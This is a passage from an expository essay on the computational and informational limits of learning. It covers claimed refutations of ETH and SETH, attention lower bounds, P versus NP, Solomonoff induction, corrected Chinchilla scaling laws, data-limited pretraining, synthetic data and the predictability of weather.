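The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large a formula must be before the new algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The version in the preprint's main text is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer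 than 2^(10^10) variables.

Passing Szeider's threshold does not make the algorithm fast. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the running time guaranteed by the proof beats exhaustive search only when the variables and clauses together number more than about 2^(10^9). The cause is the constant *C* together with a logarithm that grows very slowly. They worked out how many variables a formula would need for OpenAI's general bound to be better than 2^*n*:

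| Constant *C* | Variables needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10^32 |
| 3 | 10^126 |
| 10 | 10^3517 |

For a particularly hard kind of random formula, where a slightly better bound applies, the proof gives a constant of about 600,000.

So the limit that ETH described has disappeared in theory, but the time needed to solve real formulas still grows as it did before. These thresholds apply to OpenAI's algorithm, and a later one might have much smaller constants. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the programs engineers already use for SAT. His forecast about SETH was wrong, but this time the gap between the new algorithm and existing programs is enormous.

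The refutations also have limited use for other problems. A program can solve another problem by translating it into 3-SAT, but the translation may add variables. For *Vertex Cover* and *Independent Set*, two standard problems about networks, it adds few enough that the new bound still applies, according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026). If the solution also has to form a single connected piece, the natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra factor of log *n* outweighs the saving. The refutations don't improve on the best known methods for Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through *n* cities), which still take roughly 2^(*n*/2) and 2^*n* steps, respectively.

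Many of the old lower bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) rebuild them on a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not come close to contradicting this. For the travelling salesman problem with *n* points on a plane, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, and the Stearns–Hunt hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n*^0.49. The difference is negligible for anyone deciding whether to attempt a large problem.

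### What happened to the limit on attention

Several proofs that no method can compute full attention in less than quadratic time relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Conditional lower bounds like these are left unproven when their assumption turns out to be false.

A problem called orthogonal vectors links attention to SAT. Suppose we have two lists of *N* people, and each person has a weekly timetable with a 1 for each busy hour and a 0 for each free one. The problem is to decide whether someone on the first list and someone on the second are never busy at the same time. The direct method checks all *N*² pairs.

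Ryan Williams showed in 2005 how to turn SAT into the orthogonal vectors problem. His method splits the variables of a 40-variable formula into two halves of 20, each with about a million possible settings. For each setting, it writes a row with a 0 for every clause the setting already satisfies and a 1 for every clause it does not. The formula has a solution exactly when a row from the first list and a row from the second have no 1 in the same place. Checking all pairs takes 2^40 comparisons, the same as exhaustive search. A method that needed only *N*^1.9 steps, where *N* is the number of rows in each list, would take 2^38, and a saving of that kind for every clause length would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH).

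Attention also compares rows from two lists, by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. For two rows of 0s and 1s, the total is zero exactly when the rows never have a 1 in the same place. With suitably chosen numbers, a fast method for attention would therefore find orthogonal vectors quickly. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde used a link of this kind in 2022 to prove that attention needs close to quadratic time if SETH is true. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that a method that takes nearly linear time can approximate attention accurately when the numbers are small enough, but that under SETH no method can do much better than quadratic time once they are somewhat larger.

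SETH is now known to be false, but that doesn't give a faster way to compute attention. The proofs show how to turn fast attention into fast SAT, and nobody knows how to do the reverse. The orthogonal vectors conjecture, that no method can solve the problem in only *N*^(2 − ε) steps even when the rows are not much longer than log *N*, was still open in November 2026. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors*, notes that the new SAT algorithms are not known to help with it, and that the best method, from 2015, is only slightly faster than checking every pair. Any proof about attention that goes through orthogonal vectors can assume this conjecture instead of SETH.

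Chukhin also proved part of the conjecture without any assumption. Circuits made of "and" and "or" gates with a fixed number of layers need close to *N*² gates to solve the problem, if the rows are long enough. Ordinary computers can do much more than such circuits, so a fast program remains possible. Developers already use sparse attention, which saves work by skipping most comparisons. The lower bounds do not rule this out because they apply only to methods that stay accurate on every possible input.

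### P versus NP is still open

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines that Mark Zuckerberg asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs, but finding one seems far harder. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether NP is the same as P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of problems, including 3-SAT and finding large groups of mutual friends, are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

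One reason to believe that P and NP differ is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes that Bill Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on why people believed ETH and two conjectures about simpler problems. Gasarch could offer little evidence for those three beyond the same kind of failed search, and all three were refuted within a month. For P and NP, Gasarch also argued that a single fast algorithm would solve every problem in the class, which is better evidence but not a proof.

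Theorists are very far from a proof. Chukhin points out that nobody has even shown that some problem in NP needs Boolean circuits that grow faster than linearly with the input. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see an answer from people or machines. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians have eventually solved many problems that once looked hopeless. Results from October give some support to both views. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), these were fewer than a tenth of the problems its AI had tried, and none brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

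Whether P equals NP might also matter less than people assume. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, much like the new one for 3-SAT. Or the two classes could differ while ordinary programs still solve nearly every case people care about.

### Enough data but too little computation

A learning algorithm can fail for the same reasons as an algorithm that solves a stated problem. Its training examples may fully determine the answer, as a pseudorandom string determines the key used to generate it, but every known method of finding the answer may take far too long.

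In a network of a million people where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends would have between 30 and 40 members by chance. If the network also contains a hidden group of 100 people who are all friends with each other, that group stands out, and the data are sufficient to identify it. Counting each person's friends doesn't reveal the group, because membership adds about 50 friends, while the number of friends varies by about 500 by chance between people. A program could guess members one at a time, always choosing someone who is friends with everybody chosen so far, but it would need around 10^30 attempts. If the hidden group had 4,000 members, each would have about 2,000 extra friends, and counting would be enough. The best-known fast methods work down to groups of roughly the square root of the population, here about a thousand.

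The refutation of SETH does not close this gap. Chukhin notes that the new SAT algorithms are not known to make the search for small groups of this kind much faster. Brunner and colleagues mention a November 2026 clique algorithm by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir, but it improves only the constant in the exponent for the problem Brunner and colleagues discuss.

Parity learning becomes hard in a similar way when the examples contain mistakes. Without mistakes, a learner with enough memory can find a secret of 1,000 bits by solving about 1,000 equations. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, about 2,000 examples still determine the secret, but solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate. A sum of ten equations is right about 55% of the time, and a sum of a hundred is right barely more often than a coin toss. Picking sets of 1,000 examples until one contained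 no mistakes would take about 10^46 attempts. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a better method in 2000, which takes about 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps for a secret of *n* bits, ignoring constants. Translating the problem into 3-SAT would not help, because 2,000 equations with about 500 secret bits each need roughly a million variables. Even a 3-SAT algorithm that cut the exponent to a twentieth of the number of variables would take 2^50,000 steps.

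Cryptographers create such problems on purpose. The cipher AES scrambles blocks of 128 bits with a secret key of at least 128 bits. Two or three blocks and their scrambled versions are normally enough to determine a 128-bit key, but trying all 2^128 keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. If AES has no serious weakness, a learner without the key can only guess the next scrambled block, however many examples it has seen. That condition is an assumption, and finding a weakness would overturn it. OpenAI's SAT algorithm does not provide one, because a formula that describes AES has far fewer than 2^131071 variables. At that size, the algorithm would run an exhaustive search over many more variables than the key has bits.

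These examples need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, which would guarantee only that some cases are hard. A learner fails regularly only if typical cases are hard. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a result that turns methods for solving NP problems in the average case into methods for agnostic learning, where the examples need not fit any rule exactly and the learner only has to predict almost as well as the best rule in a given class. So if a broad family of rules is hard to learn in this sense, some problems in NP must also be hard on average.

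### What is certain

A few limits do not depend on any conjecture. The best known is Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually stop. To prove it, suppose such a program, *H*, exists. We can then write another program, *D*, that takes a program's text as input and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. *D* loops forever if *H* outputs yes and stops if *H* outputs no. When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, which contradicts the assumption that *H* is correct for every program and input.

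The proof places no limit on *H*'s speed or memory, so better hardware cannot get around it. The same obstacle makes it impossible to compute the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which would consider every program that could have produced the data. But the theorem rules out only a single program that always answers correctly. Existing tools can prove that many ordinary programs stop, and answer "don't know" for others. For a machine with fixed memory, the problem is computable but intractable, since even a computer with one kilobyte could run for up to 2^8192 steps before it had to stop or enter a loop.

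With a time limit, the same argument shows that some computable problems need exponential time. Suppose a program *F* can determine in 2^(*n*/2) steps whether any program of length *n*, given its own text, stops within 2^*n* steps. We build *D* from *F* as before and give it its own text. If *F* outputs that *D* will not stop in time, *D* stops at once, after slightly more than 2^(*n*/2) steps, well within the limit. If *F* outputs that *D* will stop in time, *D* loops forever. *F* is wrong in both cases, so no program can solve this problem in 2^(*n*/2) steps.

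Fraenkel and Lichtenstein connected this result to chess in 1981. They showed how to encode any computation of exponential length as an arrangement of pieces on a large board, so that finding the winner also gives the computation's outcome. A fast method for playing perfectly on an *n* × *n* board would therefore solve the problem we have just shown to be hard. The number of steps needed for perfect play must grow exponentially in some fixed power of *n*, whether or not P equals NP. The proof needs extremely long games, so the theorem applies to chess without the rule that ends a game after many moves with no capture or pawn move. It also doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because it describes only how the number of steps grows with board size.

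### Hard cases and typical cases

All these lower bounds concern the worst case. If 3-SAT is intractable, every algorithm is slow on some formulas, but some may still be fast on nearly all the formulas that engineers write. Standard SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They assign trial values to variables one at a time, following the consequences of each through the clauses, until two consequences contradict each other. Then they identify which trial values caused the conflict and add a clause that forbids that combination. One such clause can rule out a huge number of settings. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, where formulas can have millions of variables.

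A random formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses of three variables each has about 2^42 solutions on average, and a program soon finds one. With 600 clauses, the average is far below one, and the program usually finds a contradiction early. The hardest random formulas lie in between, at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where it is uncertain whether any solution exists. Outside such narrow ranges, exponential worst-case running time may rarely matter.

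Practical problems can also be easier because of where they come from. In simplified models of chemistry, finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet many natural proteins fold within seconds, because natural selection favoured those that could, and AI systems now predict most of their shapes well. Mathematics may be similar. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find any proof that was not too long. Nobody has such a method, but AI models still found proofs of many famous conjectures in 2026. The theorems people care about may have proofs with more structure than an arbitrary string of symbols, although the failures on more than nine tenths of OpenAI's list suggest that many are harder to prove.

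An intelligent machine can also settle for an approximate answer. For the travelling salesman problem with points on a plane, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, of the shortest. For some other problems, a good approximation is as hard to find as an exact answer. In a satisfiability problem where every clause has three different variables, a random setting satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight combinations of values breaks a clause. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every clause.

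Vertex Cover lies between these two. An example is watching every street in a city with as few cameras as possible, when a camera at a junction covers all the streets that meet there. A simple method picks any unwatched street, puts a camera at both ends, and repeats until every street is watched. The streets it picks never share a junction, and any solution needs at least one camera for each of them, so the method uses at most twice the minimum number of cameras. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, which, together with earlier work, implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed ratio below 2 unless P equals NP. Real cities may still be much easier to solve than the worst case.

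Intractability matters most when an opponent chooses the problem or when a nearly right answer is worthless. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% too long, but a codebreaker with 127 correct bits of a 128-bit key still cannot read the message. If the cipher is good, the codebreaker can only find out how close the guess was by trying neighbouring keys.

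## Information missing from the data

A learner with unlimited computing power may still not find the answer if its data do not determine it. The codebreaker has the opposite problem, with enough information but too little computing power. We can start with an ideal learner, whose computing power is unlimited, to see how much information alone limits learning.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff described such a learner in 1964. It reads a sequence of bits and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be a 1. It considers every program that could be producing the sequence. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*L*, and the learner drops it as soon as its output disagrees with the data. If *M*(*x*) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with *x*, the probability that a 1 follows *x* is *M*(*x* followed by 1) / *M*(*x*).

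Suppose the first 40 bits are 01 repeated twenty times. A 30-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 40-bit program prints 01 twenty times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the first program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 0. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

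In 1978 Solomonoff proved how quickly this predictor learns. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities of the environment, meaning whatever process produces the bits. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

(ln 2)/2 × *K*.

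For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 347. If a prediction is wrong by one half, its square is 0.25, so the predictor can make at most about 1,390 errors of that size on average. It can make about 35,000 errors of a tenth. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it adds up the errors for both possible bits.)

The bound holds because the mixture includes the true environment with a weight of about 2^−*K*, so it gives any sequence at least 2^−*K* times its true probability. Its total loss is therefore at most *K* bits higher than that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. If the true probability is *p* and the prediction is *q*, a standard inequality shows that the extra expected loss is at least 2(*p* − *q*)²/ln 2 bits. Summing this over all steps gives the bound. Marcus Hutter later compared how many errors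 the two predictors make, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

Even this predictor needs data before it can predict accurately. Suppose an environment repeats a block of 1,000 random bits forever. The shortest program that generates the sequence is usually a little over 1,000 bits long, because it has to contain the block. The first time through, no predictor can do better than assigning each bit a probability of one half, so the total expected squared error is at least 1,000 × 0.25, or 250. Unlimited computation cannot remove that error, because the predictor has not yet seen the bits.

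### Acting on the predictions

In 2000, Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every program that fits its history, giving shorter programs more weight as Solomonoff's predictor does, and uses the mixture to predict what would follow each possible action. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose later actions the same way.

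AIXI can run experiments, so it can collect information that a passive learner would have to wait for. But some experiments cannot be repeated. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors, one leading to a reward and the other to a room it can never leave. If nothing in its history distinguishes them, unlimited computation does not help it choose.

One objection to both ideals is that program length depends on the programming language. A program in one language also runs in another if we add an interpreter, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, an environment that needs 1,000 bits in the first language needs up to 11,000 in the second, and the error bound rises from about 347 to about 3,800. Solomonoff's predictor eventually recovers from a bad choice of language, but AIXI may not. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that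 some languages make AIXI predict disaster from any change in its behaviour, so it never takes an action that could disprove the prediction.

The other objection is that nobody can build either machine, because the halting problem makes them uncomputable. A machine with arbitrarily large but finite processing power could run every program up to some length for some number of steps, and predict from those. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a very close approximation can fail badly. For example, a predictor might differ from the ideal one only after a certain opening, to which the ideal predictor assigns an extremely low probability. The difference hardly affects its average performance, but in an environment that always begins with that opening, the approximate predictor can be wrong again and again.

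The total error in such a case can grow in proportion to the average gap multiplied by 2^*K*. With a gap of one billionth and an environment of 50 bits, the error can reach about a million, ignoring constants, while the exact predictor's error is at most 17. This is a worst case built to defeat the approximation, but it shows that a small average gap does not guarantee a small error in a particular environment.

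### What a language model cannot predict

Language models are far from this ideal, but a formula from 2022 separates their shortage of information from their shortage of parameters. The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs.

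*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. For example, several days of the week could follow "The parcel arrived on", and no amount of other text would reveal which one the writer had in mind. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

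The first published fit of the formula was wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The original paper also rounded the exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. Margins of error as narrow as those it reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

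The two fits divide the loss differently. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give these figures, in natural logarithms:

| Part of the loss | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Too few parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Too little text | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |

Under the corrected formula, unlimited parameters would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, raising the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 15.1%. Unlimited text as well would raise that probability to 16.2%, and the remaining loss is irreducible. Halving the data term takes almost seven times as much text with the corrected exponent of 0.366, and more than eleven times as much with the original exponent.

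*E* is a delicate extrapolation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models with and without *E*, and leaving it out changed the exponent for model size by almost a factor of two. Other formulas may fit better. *Skaling* (2026) links the effects of model size and data instead of adding them, and in one large set of runs it predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the additive formula's error. If the two effects are linked, removing one term also changes the other. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that with enough compute the loss is almost entirely *E*, so the formula no longer helps a developer choose between models.

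The value of *E* also depends on the text. OpenAI's models have reached a loss of about 0.76 on the company's own code, far below 1.8, because code is more predictable than web pages. Nobody knows the irreducible loss for that code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed this unknown among the difficulties of using loss to set limits on AI development. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 closed about 70% of the gap to the irreducible loss if that loss is 0.7, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

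More information can lower the minimum loss. For example, a model with access to the delivery company's records could predict the day the parcel arrived. *E* is therefore the minimum loss for a model that has only the preceding text.

### Training with unlimited compute and little text

The 2022 formula assumes that a model sees each token once, so it does not show how much a developer with spare compute would gain by training on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They noted that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%.

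In one experiment, researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on other text from the same source. The usual way to make up for limited text is to use a larger model and go through the text several times. Both steps lowered the loss at first and then raised it. Models with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause is overfitting, in which models memorise details of the training text that do not occur in other text. A larger model can memorise more, and each extra pass gives it another chance to do so.

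Weight decay counteracts overfitting by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then keeps a large value only if many examples keep pushing it there. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1. For the two largest models the best setting was 3.2, more than 30 times as strong. With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

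3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

with *N* in billions of parameters. As *N* grows without limit the second part disappears, so Kim and colleagues estimated that the best possible loss with this method is 3.43.

They then trained an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same text from different random starting parameters, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a text contains many overlapping clues, and each model learns to use only some of them. Large ensembles did best when their members were trained with more passes over the text and weaker weight decay than a single model needs, perhaps because averaging cancels some of the overfitting.

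| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual method, best settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models with unlimited parameters | 3.17 |

The last three figures are extrapolations, and the last is extrapolated from another extrapolation. Kim and colleagues calculate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text, about a billion tokens, to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. They found similar savings when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but leading developers train on thousands of times more text.

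A small model can keep most of the improvement through distillation, in which a new model learns from text that an existing one has written. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model of 300 million parameters, training it on a mix of the generated text and the original tokens. The distilled model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

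In a related experiment, researchers continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a set of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens. Smaller batches accounted for part of the gain.

Compute can therefore replace some data, but in these experiments it did not come close to replacing all of it. Kim and colleagues' curves imply that with unlimited text the loss would fall to about 1.9. Unlimited compute brought it from 3.75 to 3.17, about a third of the way. Better methods might lower the loss further with the same 200 million tokens, so some of the remaining gap could be due to the algorithms rather than missing information.

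### Later experiments

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the 2022 formula. Let *U* be the number of different tokens and *R* the number of extra passes. Their simplest version is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^*b* + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*.

Repeated text reduces the third term, as fresh text would, but also adds a penalty. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or the text half as long. In the most detailed version, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

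They tested the formula by using it to plan training runs. In one case the budget was 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

| Formula used for planning | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula from 2022 | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula with diminishing returns | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Formula with an overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

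Weight decay at ten times the usual strength reduced the penalty by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' results.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took the idea of many models further, citing Solomonoff's predictor as their inspiration. To avoid wasting compute by training every model from scratch, they trained only two and saved a copy of each after every two passes through the text. They raised the learning rate at the start of each cycle to move the model away from its previous state. After a few cycles, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it. This produced 128 different models. The researchers weighted them by their performance on held-out text, because Solomonoff's weights depend on program length, which nobody can compute.

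With 100 million tokens, this method needed only about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256. The longest run, 960 passes, was 12.9 times as data-efficient as the baseline for that experiment, compared with about 10 times for the ordinary ensemble. The 12.9 figure is not comparable with 5.17, because this baseline is weaker than Kim and colleagues' usual method. Gains shrank rapidly with more passes, and going from 256 to 960 lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987.

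### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for some training on the same text more than once. The paper projects that developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

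Such forecasts have changed before. In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. The discovery that models can train on the same text a few times increased it by another factor of two to five.

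Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, at 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of text is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 53 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so if compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest runs will reach that size in a little under three years. Companies often train smaller models on more text because such models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner. Once it is exhausted, developers can still enlarge their models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

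By the corrected 2022 formula, a model with unlimited parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss only about 0.01 above the floor. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy, so even this small gap could include large errors on a few of them. A model would have the same gap if it predicted 999 tokens in every thousand as well as possible and gave the remaining one a probability 22,000 times too low. That token could be the one that states a rare fact. The calculation also extrapolates to hundreds of times more text than the formula was fitted on.

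### Can a machine make its own data?

A developer who runs out of text can have a model write more, but whether that helps depends on what the new text could contain. Suppose a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen people a question and 60 answer yes. The true share in the population could easily be 52% or 68%. A computer can simulate a million more people who each say yes with a probability of 60%, and the result will be almost exactly 60%, but the researcher will know no more about the population than before. The data processing inequality is a general theorem that no calculation on a set of data can add information about their source.

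Synthetic text can nevertheless make a model better, because models do not extract everything from their data the first time. When Kim and colleagues distilled a model with 300 million parameters into a new one of the same size, the student did better than its teacher. The student's loss was about 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained without distillation. One theory is that the student in effect combines what two separately trained models would learn. Another reason, according to Mandal and colleagues, is that the original text shows only which token came next, while a teacher's full prediction also shows which other tokens would have been plausible. For example, a text that continues "She poured a cup of" with "tea" does not show that "coffee" would also have fitted.

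Training only on a model's own output can make the next model worse. Suppose a word occurs once in a million tokens. If a model generates a million tokens at random, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears, and a successor trained only on that text would have no examples of it. More rare words and facts disappear with each generation. Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this.

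In a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Adding the rewritten versions to the training text lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much data. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised this multiple to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document follows from the part before raised it to 1.80. The joined texts worked best with the original at the end, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed document from looser versions is harder and so teaches the model more.

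Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the documents. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as many as the experiment allowed, and some of its knowledge may have ended up in the rewritten text. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the benefit, because more capable student models benefited more. To rule out any contribution from that knowledge, someone would have to train the rewriting model on the same 200 million tokens, but a model trained on so little text cannot reliably follow instructions.

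### Games, proofs and measurements

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without human games, by playing 44 million games against itself. It became stronger than the best existing chess program. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from every position. In Kolmogorov's sense, a complete table of perfect play therefore contains hardly more information than the rules. AlphaZero needed computation rather than more information, and self-play was a way of using it.

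A model can also invent a mathematical statement, try to prove it, and check the proof with a program such as Lean. If the proof passes, the model has a correct new example to train on. Nobody had to supply the answer, because the axioms and rules of logic already implied it.

A machine cannot deduce the depth of a particular lake from the rules it has, nor the number of fish in it, nor the text of a letter that burned before anyone copied it. It can estimate the depth from the shape of the surrounding hills, but to know it, someone has to measure it with a line or sonar. More computing power can make each measurement more useful, for instance by choosing where to measure next, but it cannot replace the measurement.

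Chemists usually measure the melting point of a new compound, but a machine with unlimited processing power could calculate it from the positions and charges of the atoms, using well-understood laws of physics. Such a machine could replace many laboratory measurements, but not those that depend on the particular state of a person or place. A patient's response to a drug, for example, depends on thousands of details of that patient's body, which a doctor would first have to record. Experiments can also remain slow however quickly a machine analyses the results, as when a trial has to follow patients for five years.

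### Weather and the limits of measurement

We know the laws of motion for weather well and take enormous numbers of measurements every day, but small errors in the measurements grow. Suppose errors double every two days. A forecast that starts with a temperature error of 0.1 degrees is then wrong by 3.2 degrees after ten days, which makes it nearly useless. With measurements 1,000 times better, the error starts at 0.0001 degrees and takes about 30 days to reach the same size. The thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2^10 and each doubling takes two days. Once a computer can solve the equations accurately, a faster one does not extend the forecast.

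The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in a storm a thousand kilometres wide, and spread to larger features as they grow. Measuring ever smaller details therefore adds less and less time to a forecast. If the first improvement added 5 days, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 10 days, even with nearly perfect instruments. This is the strict form of the butterfly effect, and it led to the conventional limit of about two weeks for forecasting the weather on a particular day. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measurements ten times better would extend useful forecasts from about 10 days to as many as 15.

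AI weather models gave researchers a new way to test this limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. For past dates, the researchers adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. With the adjusted conditions, the forecasts remained useful for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit.

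Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. The experiment shows that suitable starting conditions exist for GraphCast. Because a set of starting conditions contains a huge number of values, adjusting them may also have compensated for faults in the model. The researchers checked this by giving the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts also improved, but by less. They concluded that the adjustments partly corrected measurement errors and partly GraphCast's biases.

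The main reason for doubt is that AI models may not reproduce the butterfly effect. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather by making very small changes to its starting conditions. Such changes grow very quickly at first in physics-based models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather, so weather wrongly appeared to have no limit of predictability. If GraphCast behaves the same way, a 33-day forecast may be possible in the model but not in the atmosphere. Agreement between the two AI models does little to remove this doubt, because both were trained on the same historical records. A stronger test would be to run a detailed physical model from the adjusted conditions and check whether its forecasts are still accurate after a month.

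Researchers disagree about whether it matters that accurate AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich argued in 2014 that butterflies have little practical importance, because tiny errors in large weather systems limit forecasts as much as errors in the smallest features do. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses whether the effect's absence from these models is a strength or a flaw. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) cites work from both sides.

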